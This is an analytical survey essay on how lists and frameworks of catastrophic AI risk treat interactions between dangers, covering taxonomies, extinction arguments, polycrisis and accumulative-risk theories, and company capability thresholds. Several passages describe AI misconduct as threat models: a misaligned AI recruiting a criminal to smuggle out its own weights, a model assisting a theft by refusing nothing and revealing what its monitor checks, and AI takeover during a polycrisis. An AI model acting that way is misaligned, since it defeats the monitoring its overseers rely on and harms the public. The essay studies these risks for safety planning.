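Most people who write lists of AI catastrophes know that the dangers interact, and they often say so or give an example, but few analyse the interaction. That would require identifying what connects the dangers and estimating, or testing, how much the connection changes the probability or the harm. American nuclear engineers do this kind of analysis when they check a severe earthquake together with a 25-year flood.

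Whether an event looks like a single danger or a combination also depends on what the author counts as one entry. Suppose criminals steal an AI model from a careless company and use it to shut down a power grid. This would be one entry on a list of harms, a cyberattack, but two on a list of causes, the company's carelessness and the criminals' malice.

### Four causes of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted AI catastrophes by cause:

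- malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems;
- organisational risks, meaning accidents at the organisations that build and run AI;
- rogue AIs, which pursue goals of their own and which people can't control.

These categories overlap. Deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent is malicious use, but the agent is then a rogue AI. Theft of an AI system comes under organisational risks, although the thieves are malicious. The AI race makes the other three more likely, so it is a possible common cause of them as well as a category. Adding up the probabilities of the four would count some catastrophes twice.

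Near the end of their paper, Hendrycks and his co-authors devote about a page to connections between their four categories of risk. In one example, which involves three of the categories, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. In another, a race and a poor safety culture lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety. Development speeds up, which intensifies the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. A third example concerns the amount of harm more than its probability. If armies have deployed AI weapons, losing control of AI would kill more people.

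The examples are specific enough to be useful. A company that took the first one seriously could protect its security budget from competitive pressure. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate how much a race raises the chance of a leak, so readers can't tell whether this chain deserves more attention than an ordinary theft from a company under no competitive pressure.

AISES, an online textbook and course on AI safety, begins with the same four categories and has a section on how they connect. The section's summary, *Discussion of Connections Between Risks*, warns that it "would be a mistake to address each AI risk in isolation". Later chapters, on accident models and complex systems, cover some of the tools for avoiding that mistake. But since the textbook repeats the 2023 scheme, it is weak evidence that AI safety researchers in general pay attention to combinations of risks.

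### Sorting by who means harm

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks into four areas according to which defences would work against them. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. In mistakes, the AI does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, when no single one of them is at fault.

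They write that the areas in this scheme are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they expect many real cases to be mixtures. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. In such cases they would mainly combine the defences from each area, and they leave defences designed specifically for combinations to future work.

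Using both sets of defences is a reasonable start, but one failure can disable the defence against the other. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and a separate monitor checks whatever the model agrees to do. Of 100 requests for help with a theft, the model refuses 90 and the monitor catches 9 of the other 10, so one gets through. If the model is trying to help the theft succeed, it refuses none, and 10 get through even if the monitor still catches nine in ten. More will get through if the model tells the thief what the monitor looks for. Testing the model's refusals and the monitor separately, with an honest model, would not reveal that one failure can weaken the response to another.

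Shah and his colleagues do plan for a dishonest model. Their second line of defence against misalignment treats the AI as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. That would help against the smuggling plot too. But they leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan, so of the six possible pairs among the four risk areas, only misuse with misalignment falls wholly within its scope.

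Misalignment and misuse are also connected in another way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that an AI aligned with its users' goals could be dangerous when those users want to do harm. They compare technical approaches to alignment and argue that many current ones plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although in principle others need not. A planner who simply added defences against misuse to defences against misalignment would miss that reducing one danger can increase the other, even if the two never happen together.

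### Six dangers and seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, went further than most in describing how each danger works. The six dangers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each by seven attributes:

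| Attribute | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to do harm |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm |
| Polarity | Whether one agent is involved or several |
| Linearity | Whether causes lead straight to harm or through feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity |
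| Order | Whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect |

Several of these attributes describe interactions, but only within a single danger. Gradual loss of control, for example, involves many agents and feedback loops. Chin then draws a separate flowchart for each danger, from its source to the final harm.

The flowcharts show that the dangers are hard to separate. In the flowchart for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones. Biological weapons also have their own entry, where Chin assumes that a human attacker intends the harm. Chin suggests checking customers' identities as one defence against intentional harm, but this may do little to stop an AI that makes the weapon itself.

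After carefully analyzing the six dangers separately, Chin ends by acknowledging that real ones are "far more complex and interconnected". In Chin's example, an AI race raises international tension, and an authoritarian government then uses AI to launch a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. Chin calls this a polycrisis but does not draw a flowchart for it.

Regulators can also treat interaction as an attribute of individual risks. Chin reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The code also lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics to consider when selecting risks. A company therefore has a reason to ask whether a risk tends to spread, though the code does not list any pair of risks as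 a separate entry.

### A list of lists

The largest collection of AI risks is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In August 2024 it held about 770 categories of risk from 43 published lists, according to *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a paper about the database, counts 1,725 categories from 74 documents in its March 2026 revision.

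The AI Risk Repository classifies risks in two ways. The first is by cause: whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the AI's release. Each risk gets only one answer to each question. The second is by type of harm or hazard, in seven domains and 24 subdomains, and a risk can belong to more than one.

The database doesn't record links between entries. Slattery and his colleagues write that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, or "interactions between risks". The closest category is a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which includes cascading failures among AI systems. Only about five of the source documents (7%) cover it. When coding risks by cause, they put about a fifth under "other", because the source was unclear about who was responsible or attributed the risk to the interaction between people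 and AI. They add that the sources rarely explained how such interactions work.

A list that omits some subdomains misses an even larger share of the pairs between them. The average list covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Eight subdomains form 28 pairs, while 24 form 276, so even analysing every pair on an average list would cover only about a tenth of the pairs in the database.

This doesn't prove that researchers have neglected interactions. Slattery's team looked for broad classifications and excluded documents that dealt with one category of risk or with methods of assessing risk, so their search could easily miss a paper that analysed a single link between risks in depth. Their method can also separate a list from its author's warnings. Version 4 added Chin's scheme, whose six dangers fit easily into a database of categories, but the passage about how those dangers interconnect does not.

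The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. If a criminal exploits a malfunction, the incident belongs in both of the first two categories.

A list of failures can also show how one can lead to another. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) does this for six recurring problems for people who work with AI, such as misplaced trust and loss of skill. For instance, an AI system may explain its advice to prevent blind trust, but in so much detail that a tired doctor stops checking it and accepts the answer. The paper's model concerns workplaces rather than catastrophes. It is also conceptual, so it shows possible routes from one problem to another without measuring how often failures follow them.

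### One danger at a time

Some researchers ask whether a particular danger could be catastrophic by itself. In 2025 RAND, an American policy research institute, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. It treated nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate as separate cases. RAND's Michael Vermeer explained the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* According to its subheading, "a little math" shows that this wouldn't be easy.

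Separate results can't settle what would happen if the dangers came together. Imagine three disasters, each of which would kill 99% of the world's 8 billion people and leave 80 million alive. If surviving one disaster has nothing to do with surviving the others, all three together would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,000

people. But if the same remote communities would survive all three, there would still be 80 million survivors. And if the first disaster destroyed the farms and hospitals that people needed to live through the next, there might be fewer than 8,000. The answer depends almost entirely on how the disasters are connected, which nobody can learn by studying each one alone.

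*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI that had already taken control could use many methods. It might order some people to kill others, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext, and it would have no deadline. On this view, loss of control is a common cause of whatever attacks follow, and it also removes the people who would have organised a defence. The argument depends on the AI first taking control, a step that many sceptics doubt.

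Forecasting surveys raise a similar problem when they ask for a separate probability for each cause. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, discusses threats including nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology, and includes experts' estimates of likelihood where available. If a survey asks about AI and engineered diseases separately, experts have to decide where to count a disease that a terrorist designs with AI. Some may count it under both, and others may leave it out because it seems to belong to neither.

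A survey that also asks for the total can reveal some of this. Suppose an expert gives AI a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, engineered disease 2%, and either or both 4%. Then

P(both) = 3% + 2% − 4% = 1%

so the expert must expect the causes to overlap, even though no question asked about it. If the total were 6% instead, the expert would be allowing for something that neither question covered. It might be another cause altogether, or two failures that would each be harmless alone. The survey can't show which, and with many causes the sum doesn't reveal which ones overlap. The total also includes only what the expert thought of, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people give too little weight to whatever the form leaves out.

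The word "independent" can add to the confusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defends the view that AI poses several "independent" catastrophic risks. Its point is that solving one problem would not solve the rest. For example, an AI that obeys its owner perfectly could still help that owner take over the world. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the risks statistically independent. If a race led companies to neglect both alignment and security, misalignment and misuse would both become more likely.

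### Stories with several failures

AI forecasters sometimes combine risks from several domains, most clearly in their stories. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025, China steals an advanced model from an American company, the theft intensifies the race between the two countries, and the company keeps using an AI that it has reason to distrust. In one of the two endings, AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Most lists would treat the theft, the race, the misalignment and the biological attack as separate entries, but in this scenario each helps cause the next.

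A writer who has to explain what happens next can hardly avoid linking one failure to another. The story also shows where someone might have stopped the sequence, for example by protecting the model better. But it follows only a few paths, so it doesn't show which other combinations of failures are possible, or whether the same failures would do as much harm in a different order. Readers who find those paths convincing may also overestimate how likely they are, as people generally do with detailed scenarios.

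Surveys also tend to separate lists of dangers from stories that combine them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey of AI dangers, divides its main discussion into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It has a separate section on conditions such as races and accidents, and puts the story *AI 2027* in an appendix. The main text covers single dangers and the appendix describes a combination, but readers still have to connect the two.

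### Putting a price on imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write a detailed account of an AI catastrophe and a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. An agency would then update its estimate of the total risk, publish the results and start again with a new story. The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks.

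They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each new story moves one catastrophe out of the last group. For any type of catastrophe k, let λ be how often it happens per year and ξ the average loss when it does. The average yearly loss from all the types together is then

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₖξₖ

An analyst who doesn't use the method, and has probability π of thinking of a given catastrophe anyway, underestimates its yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ on average, where λ is the catastrophe's yearly rate and ξ is the loss each time it happens. For example, a disaster that costs $100 billion and happens once in 200 years has an average loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would miss $400 million of that on average.

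Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is sensible because a vivid story can seem likelier than it is, and an underwriter who didn't write it has less reason to defend it. The writers must also include at least one decision by a person or an AI that, made differently, would have prevented the disaster. This makes the story useful for prevention even if its probability is only a guess.

The method allows for combinations within a story, but its arithmetic doesn't account for connections between types of catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues note that types can be added up only if they don't overlap. Yet one of their examples, damage to power grids and transport that spreads to financial markets, would fit at least two of the types they list. Types also commonly overlap in the lists from Google DeepMind and MIT.

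Their formula for the spread of possible losses has a related problem. For two losses, the full formula for variance, a measure of that spread, is

Var(L₁ + L₂) = Var(L₁) + Var(L₂) + 2Cov(L₁, L₂)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if the losses tend to rise together. Carpenter and his colleagues leave it out because they treat the types as independent. If two equally costly disasters always struck together, the true variance would be twice what their formula gives. The average could still be right, as with the two towns on one river, but they would underestimate the chance of an enormous loss.

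They acknowledge that different risks can be "correlated and cascading", and say they could modify the model to allow for this. They are probably right that imagining more disasters would improve estimates either way. But they have not yet modified the model, and the method is still a proposal. They suggest that the best way to find out whether it works is to try it.

### How far the gap recurs

| List or study | What one entry is | Can entries overlap? | Where interactions appear |
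|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A cause of catastrophe | Yes | About a page of examples, with no estimates |
| Shah and colleagues | An area of risk, mostly defined by who intends harm | Yes, as they say | One mixed example; special defences left to future work |
| Chin | A danger with seven attributes | Yes, in the flowcharts | Within each danger; one example of several together |
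| Slattery and colleagues | A risk category from another list | Yes, by domain | Not recorded, except for multi-agent risks |
| RAND's extinction report | A way AI might kill everyone | Possibly | Cases taken separately |
| Surveys by cause | A named cause | Often | At most, implied by the total |
| *AI 2027* | A chain of events | Does not apply | Throughout, but along only a few paths |
| Carpenter and colleagues | A type of catastrophe, with a probability and a loss | Not if the sums are to work | Within stories, but not between types |

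The gap in AI lists resembles the one in Britain's risk register more than the one in the chemical-accident rule. The chemical rule requires a plant owner to count one tank and ignore the next. AI lists, like the British register, usually include a warning that dangers interact, but then describe each one separately. None of the lists in the table has an equivalent of the nuclear engineers' rule, which specifies how large a flood to combine with how large an earthquake.

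AI researchers have a better excuse than most planners for not calculating joint probabilities. Engineers have long records of floods and earthquakes, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Researchers can still study how failures interact without such records. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined how alignment techniques affect misuse, and a company could measure how often a model's refusals and its monitor fail on the same request.

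Not every list needs to cover combinations. A library can shelve books on floods and earthquakes separately without harm. Separate categories become a problem when people use them to decide what to check. Slattery and colleagues suggest that auditors organise their work around the seven domains, and recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A reviewer could complete that checklist without considering how any two subdomains interact.

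## The argument that interacting AI harms could add up to catastrophe

Lists of AI dangers usually give little space to how those dangers interact, but two philosophers have made this their main subject. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause a cluster of harms that make each other much worse and end in catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI harms could weaken society for years until one more shock makes it collapse.

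Both are concerned with existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An irreversible collapse of civilisation would count, and so would an endless dictatorship. Bales doesn't claim that such an outcome is likely. He compares his work to NASA engineers' search for plausible ways a space mission could fail, which doesn't require them to show that it will.

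### Bales's three premises

The argument has three premises:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- The harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined harm will cause an existential catastrophe, or amount to one.

All three could be true even if the interactions made no difference to the outcome. For example, one harm might be catastrophic by itself while the others only added to the damage. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that a stronger premise could rule this out. He keeps the weaker one but focuses on cases where interaction makes the catastrophe much worse or more likely.

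He also makes three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that no single actor dominates the world, so governments and companies can still check each other, as they could even when the United States had no rival after the Cold War. The second is that change is fast, but people can keep up with it if they use AI tools and make their institutions more agile. The third is that no AI agent pursues a goal insatiably, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

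These assumptions exclude the best-known AI disaster scenario, in which a superintelligent system suddenly seizes control. Bales asks what could go wrong even if that never happened. He doesn't defend the assumptions, so his conclusion applies only to futures where they hold, at least at first.

The harms he describes are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. They don't all have to happen. For scale, he mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is a serious loss, but an ordinary cyberattack like this is still far from an existential catastrophe.

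The argument works only if AI makes matters worse than they would be without it. People already crash cars and misread X-rays, so an AI that does the same adds to the harm only if it does so more often or on a larger scale. Bales points out that an AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more damage if one of its mistakes could bring down a whole network.

The premise that AI will cause several harms is the easiest of the three to accept, and it has become easier since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. He warned that his account would soon be out of date, and his description of AI's hacking skills as rudimentary is no longer true.

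### Damage to society's capacity to respond

Bales gives a few examples of harms that interact in pairs. Hackers might steal the designs of weapons that AI helped to develop, or inequality might alienate people and make them more likely to believe disinformation. But he relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms could weaken a whole society's ability to respond to any problem, so that other harms do more damage.

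Suppose AI causes three harms, each of which would do 100 units of damage if nobody responded. Society normally prevents 90% of the damage, so each harm does 10 units alone and the sum is 30. Now suppose that each harm lowers society's ability to prevent the other two by 10 percentage points. When all three happen together, society prevents only 70% of the damage from each, and the total is

3 × 100 × (1 − 0.7) = 90

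The total has tripled, although none of the harms has become more powerful.

Bales describes four ways in which this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. Drawing on work by Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson, Bales argues that rising inequality makes more people want to join the elite, to escape relative poverty and to gain power. Those who can't get in have a reason to overthrow the elite, and can find support among others alienated by inequality. Unrest and attempted coups then leave the state less able to govern.

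AI harms could also exhaust the people and institutions that respond to them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's hospitals had little spare capacity at the worst times. After a series of disasters, people may become defeatist and fail to use even the resources they still have.

Rich people might not notice the harms, or might have little reason to stop them. If an accident shuts a public hospital, they can go to a private one, and if riots break out, they can stay in a gated community. This argument is less convincing for harms such as an engineered disease, which money does little to protect against.

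Finally, disinformation and rapid change could leave people too confused or distrustful to agree on what is wrong, let alone what to do about it.

These mechanisms give good reason to expect some harms to make others worse, but they don't show that the harms would be *much* worse together, as the premise requires. In the example above, if each harm lowered society's ability to prevent the others by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the total would be 36, only a fifth more than the sum. Bales doesn't estimate the effect's size.

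Feedback loops could make a small effect large. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation makes society function less well, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more susceptible to disinformation. If the first round does harm h, and each later round adds a fraction r of the harm from the round before, the total is

h + rh + r²h + … = h ÷ (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, the loop doubles the original harm, and if r is 0.9, it multiplies the harm by 10. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. The existence of a loop therefore says little about the danger unless somebody can estimate r.

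### Three paths to catastrophe

On Bales's first path, a few people, companies or countries gain extreme power. They have the best AI, which makes them richer and lets them obtain still better AI. Autocrats can use surveillance and autonomous weapons to control their populations, while a confused and divided society fails to enforce its antitrust laws. Bales's assumption that no one dominates the world applies only to the starting point.

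This path partly conflicts with the broken social contract, because unrest and coups weaken governments, while a lasting dictatorship needs a strong one. Bales suggests that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or that it might first weaken a state, allowing a coup whose leaders then use AI to tighten control. Both are possible, but each adds another step to the scenario.

On another path, people gradually hand most important decisions to AI, so no machine has to seize power. A company that refuses to delegate loses business to competitors that delegate, and governments face similar pressure. The AIs may then compete aggressively on behalf of narrow groups, or pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. People may struggle to change course because the elite benefits, anyone who withdraws alone falls behind, and few people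 still have the skills to do the work.

Bales acknowledges that this could happen without a polycrisis, but he thinks a polycrisis would make it more likely, because power would already be more concentrated and society less able to object.

The remaining path leads to AI takeover, which Bales's assumptions initially excluded. Sceptics doubt that an AI would be capable enough to seize control, or want power badly enough to try. Bales replies that an AI might need less capability and less desire for power in a polycrisis. Powerful people might already have given AI systems control of weapons or large organisations, and a divided society would be slower to recognise an attempted takeover and resist it. Bales concludes that takeover is more plausible amid a polycrisis than in isolation.

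This is a claim about conditional probability, and it is easy to misread. It means that if a polycrisis happened, a takeover would be more likely than it would be otherwise, not that most takeovers would follow a polycrisis. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a polycrisis, and that the chance of a takeover is 5% with one and 1% without. Then

P(takeover) = (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.014

The polycrisis makes a takeover five times as likely, but nearly two-thirds of the takeover risk still comes from futures where the polycrisis doesn't happen. People who worry about takeover would have reason to prevent the polycrisis, but they would also need to reduce the risk in those other futures.

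### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
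| How it spreads | Quickly, to almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose troubles then affect each other |
| How it develops | The AI gains power, which helps it gain more | Society loses resilience until a trigger arrives |
| What Kasirzadeh recommends | Central control of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons | Many bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find |

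Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect each other. The analyst follows a disturbance from its source through the connections that spread it, looks for loops that amplify it, and then looks for a threshold beyond which the whole system changes. She applies this method to the economy, politics and the military. In politics, for example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance.

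She illustrates the theory with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under the unusual conditions. Countries preoccupied with their own emergencies can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

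Unlike Bales's more general account, the story shows what each earlier harm contributes to the catastrophe. The cyberattack begins a cascade, and years of disinformation have weakened the response. Kasirzadeh also argues that researchers who study present harms, such as surveillance and lost jobs, may be studying the early stages of an extinction scenario, yet they often work separately from those who study extinction.

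However, the story is a weaker test of the theory. Kasirzadeh argues that a fragile society could collapse after a "modest perturbation", but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest, and it might be disastrous in a resilient society too. To show that accumulation mattered, she would have to compare the same attack on a resilient society and a fragile one, or show that a much smaller attack was enough. The story's figures for jobs and wealth are also invented.

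Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her account is too complex to be useful. She argues that the complexity is realistic and that people can use it to decide what to monitor. But a realistic account may still be untestable. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that society was near a threshold, and proposes computer simulations as a next step.

Her two kinds of risk can also occur in the same scenario. In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine AIs that slowly gather power and then destroy humanity all at once. Bales describes a similar route to takeover, with years of gradual damage before a sudden end. A later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, uses her terms to divide systemic risks and lists mass unemployment and the erosion of knowledge among the accumulative ones.

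### Where one harm ends and another begins

Bales admits that dividing AI's effects into separate harms is partly a matter of convenience. He could count disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday as two harms, but that wouldn't be useful.

How an analyst groups harms affects how much interaction there seems to be. Suppose disinformation and unemployment would each do 10 units of harm alone, but 50 together. An analyst who lists them separately finds 30 units of harm from interaction, while one who combines them under "political breakdown" finds the same total of 50 units but no interaction.

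So the premise that harms interact depends on how the list divides them, as well as on the world. The premise is still meaningful, because some divisions are more useful than others. Different people work to prevent disinformation and unemployment, using different tools, so it makes sense to list the two harms separately and then ask what each group would miss.

### When one harm reduces another

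Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other kinds of harm. A polycrisis might also make people more wary of a takeover, and AI might help governments work better. In the earlier example, suppose each harm prompted precautions that raised the share of damage society prevents from each of the other two by 4 percentage points. Society would then prevent 98% of the damage from each harm, and the total damage would be 6 units instead of 30.

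Bales mentions in footnotes that some interactions could help, and sets them aside because he wants to understand futures in which things go badly wrong. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that such a future is possible. But he also says he will assess the interaction premise by expected harm, and that average has to include the interactions that help. His argument shows how the total harm could be much worse than the sum of the individual harms, but not that it would be on average.

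*Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, a preprint that examines 14 self-reinforcing global problems, concludes that AI reinforces the polycrisis but could also counteract it. For instance, AI might improve ecological research while intensifying arms races. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that feedback need not make a system unstable, because responses can dampen a disturbance, and even feedback that amplifies one may stay within limits.

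There is good reason to doubt that accidents will prompt regulation in time. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds on Kasirzadeh's work to argue that a warning accident helps less against accumulative risks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system looked robust until it had almost no margin left, and individual failures didn't alarm regulators enough to make them tighten the rules.

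Harms will therefore dampen each other only if people notice them early and connect them to a cause. A car crash meets both conditions, but a slow decline in trust may meet neither. This is why Vredenburgh recommends testing how well a whole system would withstand a shock instead of waiting for one.

Even cautious regulators may have trouble deciding when to act. The precautionary principle tells them, roughly, to avoid choices with a significant chance of very serious harm. But suppose that each of 1,000 uses of AI adds an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time might approve them all, although the total risk would be

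1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't specify whether regulators should consider one use or all of them. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but think the principle could still work in theory. Each year of AI development makes later development harder to reverse, so regulators should count that effect in this year's risk. The accumulated risk would also eventually cross whatever limit they had set, even if nobody could say exactly when.

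### From severe harm to permanent loss

The premise that the combined harm would be an existential catastrophe is the hardest to defend. A society could suffer blackouts, riots and war and still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction throughout, and define three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. Anyone who predicts one of these has to explain why humanity would not survive or recover. Showing that a disaster would be enormous, or that society had not recovered by some date, isn't enough.

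They separate the questions with an equation. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E any of the permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all of them if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss if it comes. The first term is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people lose control gradually, without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%. Readers of a vivid account of the catastrophe may conclude that P(C) is high, but they learn little from it about Q.

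Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence of how far harm can spread, but the objection is about whether people can recover. Interconnection can also help people recover, since a country that has lost its crops or power stations can import food and equipment. Her reply would be stronger if she explained why every region would fail together and why none could rebuild.

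Bales has a better answer, at least for his first two paths. A ruler with constant surveillance and an autonomous army might be much harder to overthrow than past dictators, and companies that depended on AI might be unable to abandon it without losing to their competitors. These mechanisms could make a bad situation last, but they could also fail, because rulers quarrel, regimes make mistakes, and companies that all want to change course can ask governments for common rules. Bales usually writes that a catastrophe would follow *if* the situation persisted, which leaves open why it would persist.

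The definition of existential catastrophe also matters. Bales would count a future in which people lived reasonably well but had lost the chance of a much better one. Vredenburgh would include a future in which people survived with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues had left that outcome out of their definition. They accept that it is possible but doubt that competition with AI would produce it, because AIs that wanted resources enough to reduce people to bare subsistence would probably take the rest too.

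### Would institutions adapt in time?

Some researchers expect slow change and well-prepared institutions to contain these spirals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people adopt AI much more slowly than researchers improve it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make organisations cautious. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan wrote of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

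Slow adoption would weaken some of Bales's mechanisms more than others. If companies need years to build products and reorganise work, people have longer to find new jobs, and unemployment is less likely to break the social contract. But hackers and propagandists can use AI without waiting for institutions to adopt it. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which means defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. The follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts resilience, which spreads defences across society, with restricting access to AI, which depends on a "single chokepoint".

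Bales's argument suggests a weakness in this plan. Defences in many places can still fail from a common cause if they all need money, reliable information and trusted institutions, which a polycrisis would damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes that society build resilience by getting better at a repeated cycle of adapting to AI. This also depends on society having the capacity to keep adapting.

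Slow change also doesn't rule out accumulative risk, which is slow by definition. Bales already assumes that people can keep up with events, so his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is less about speed than about whether people will use the time well. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with Kasirzadeh's and conclude that accumulative risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

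History supports some optimism. Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators to manage their dangers. As they say, this shows that institutions can improve, but not that they will improve quickly enough.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the expectation of slow change. It expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years, producing systems capable enough to invalidate calculations based on today's limits. If so, Bales's assumption that change will be slow enough for people to follow might hold for only a few years. He thinks even a short period like this could matter, because how well people handled it might affect what came afterwards.

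## Whether AI tests look for interacting failures

AI companies mostly test their models for one danger at a time. Their published safety frameworks set out the dangers they look for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The leading companies organise these frameworks by danger and mention only a few connections between dangers. Most of the evidence on how AI failures interact comes from experiments and incidents, and some of those failures would not show up in a test of a single model.

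### A threshold for each danger

The basic tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which set such thresholds. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four:

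| Threshold | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
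| Automated research | Do or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI |

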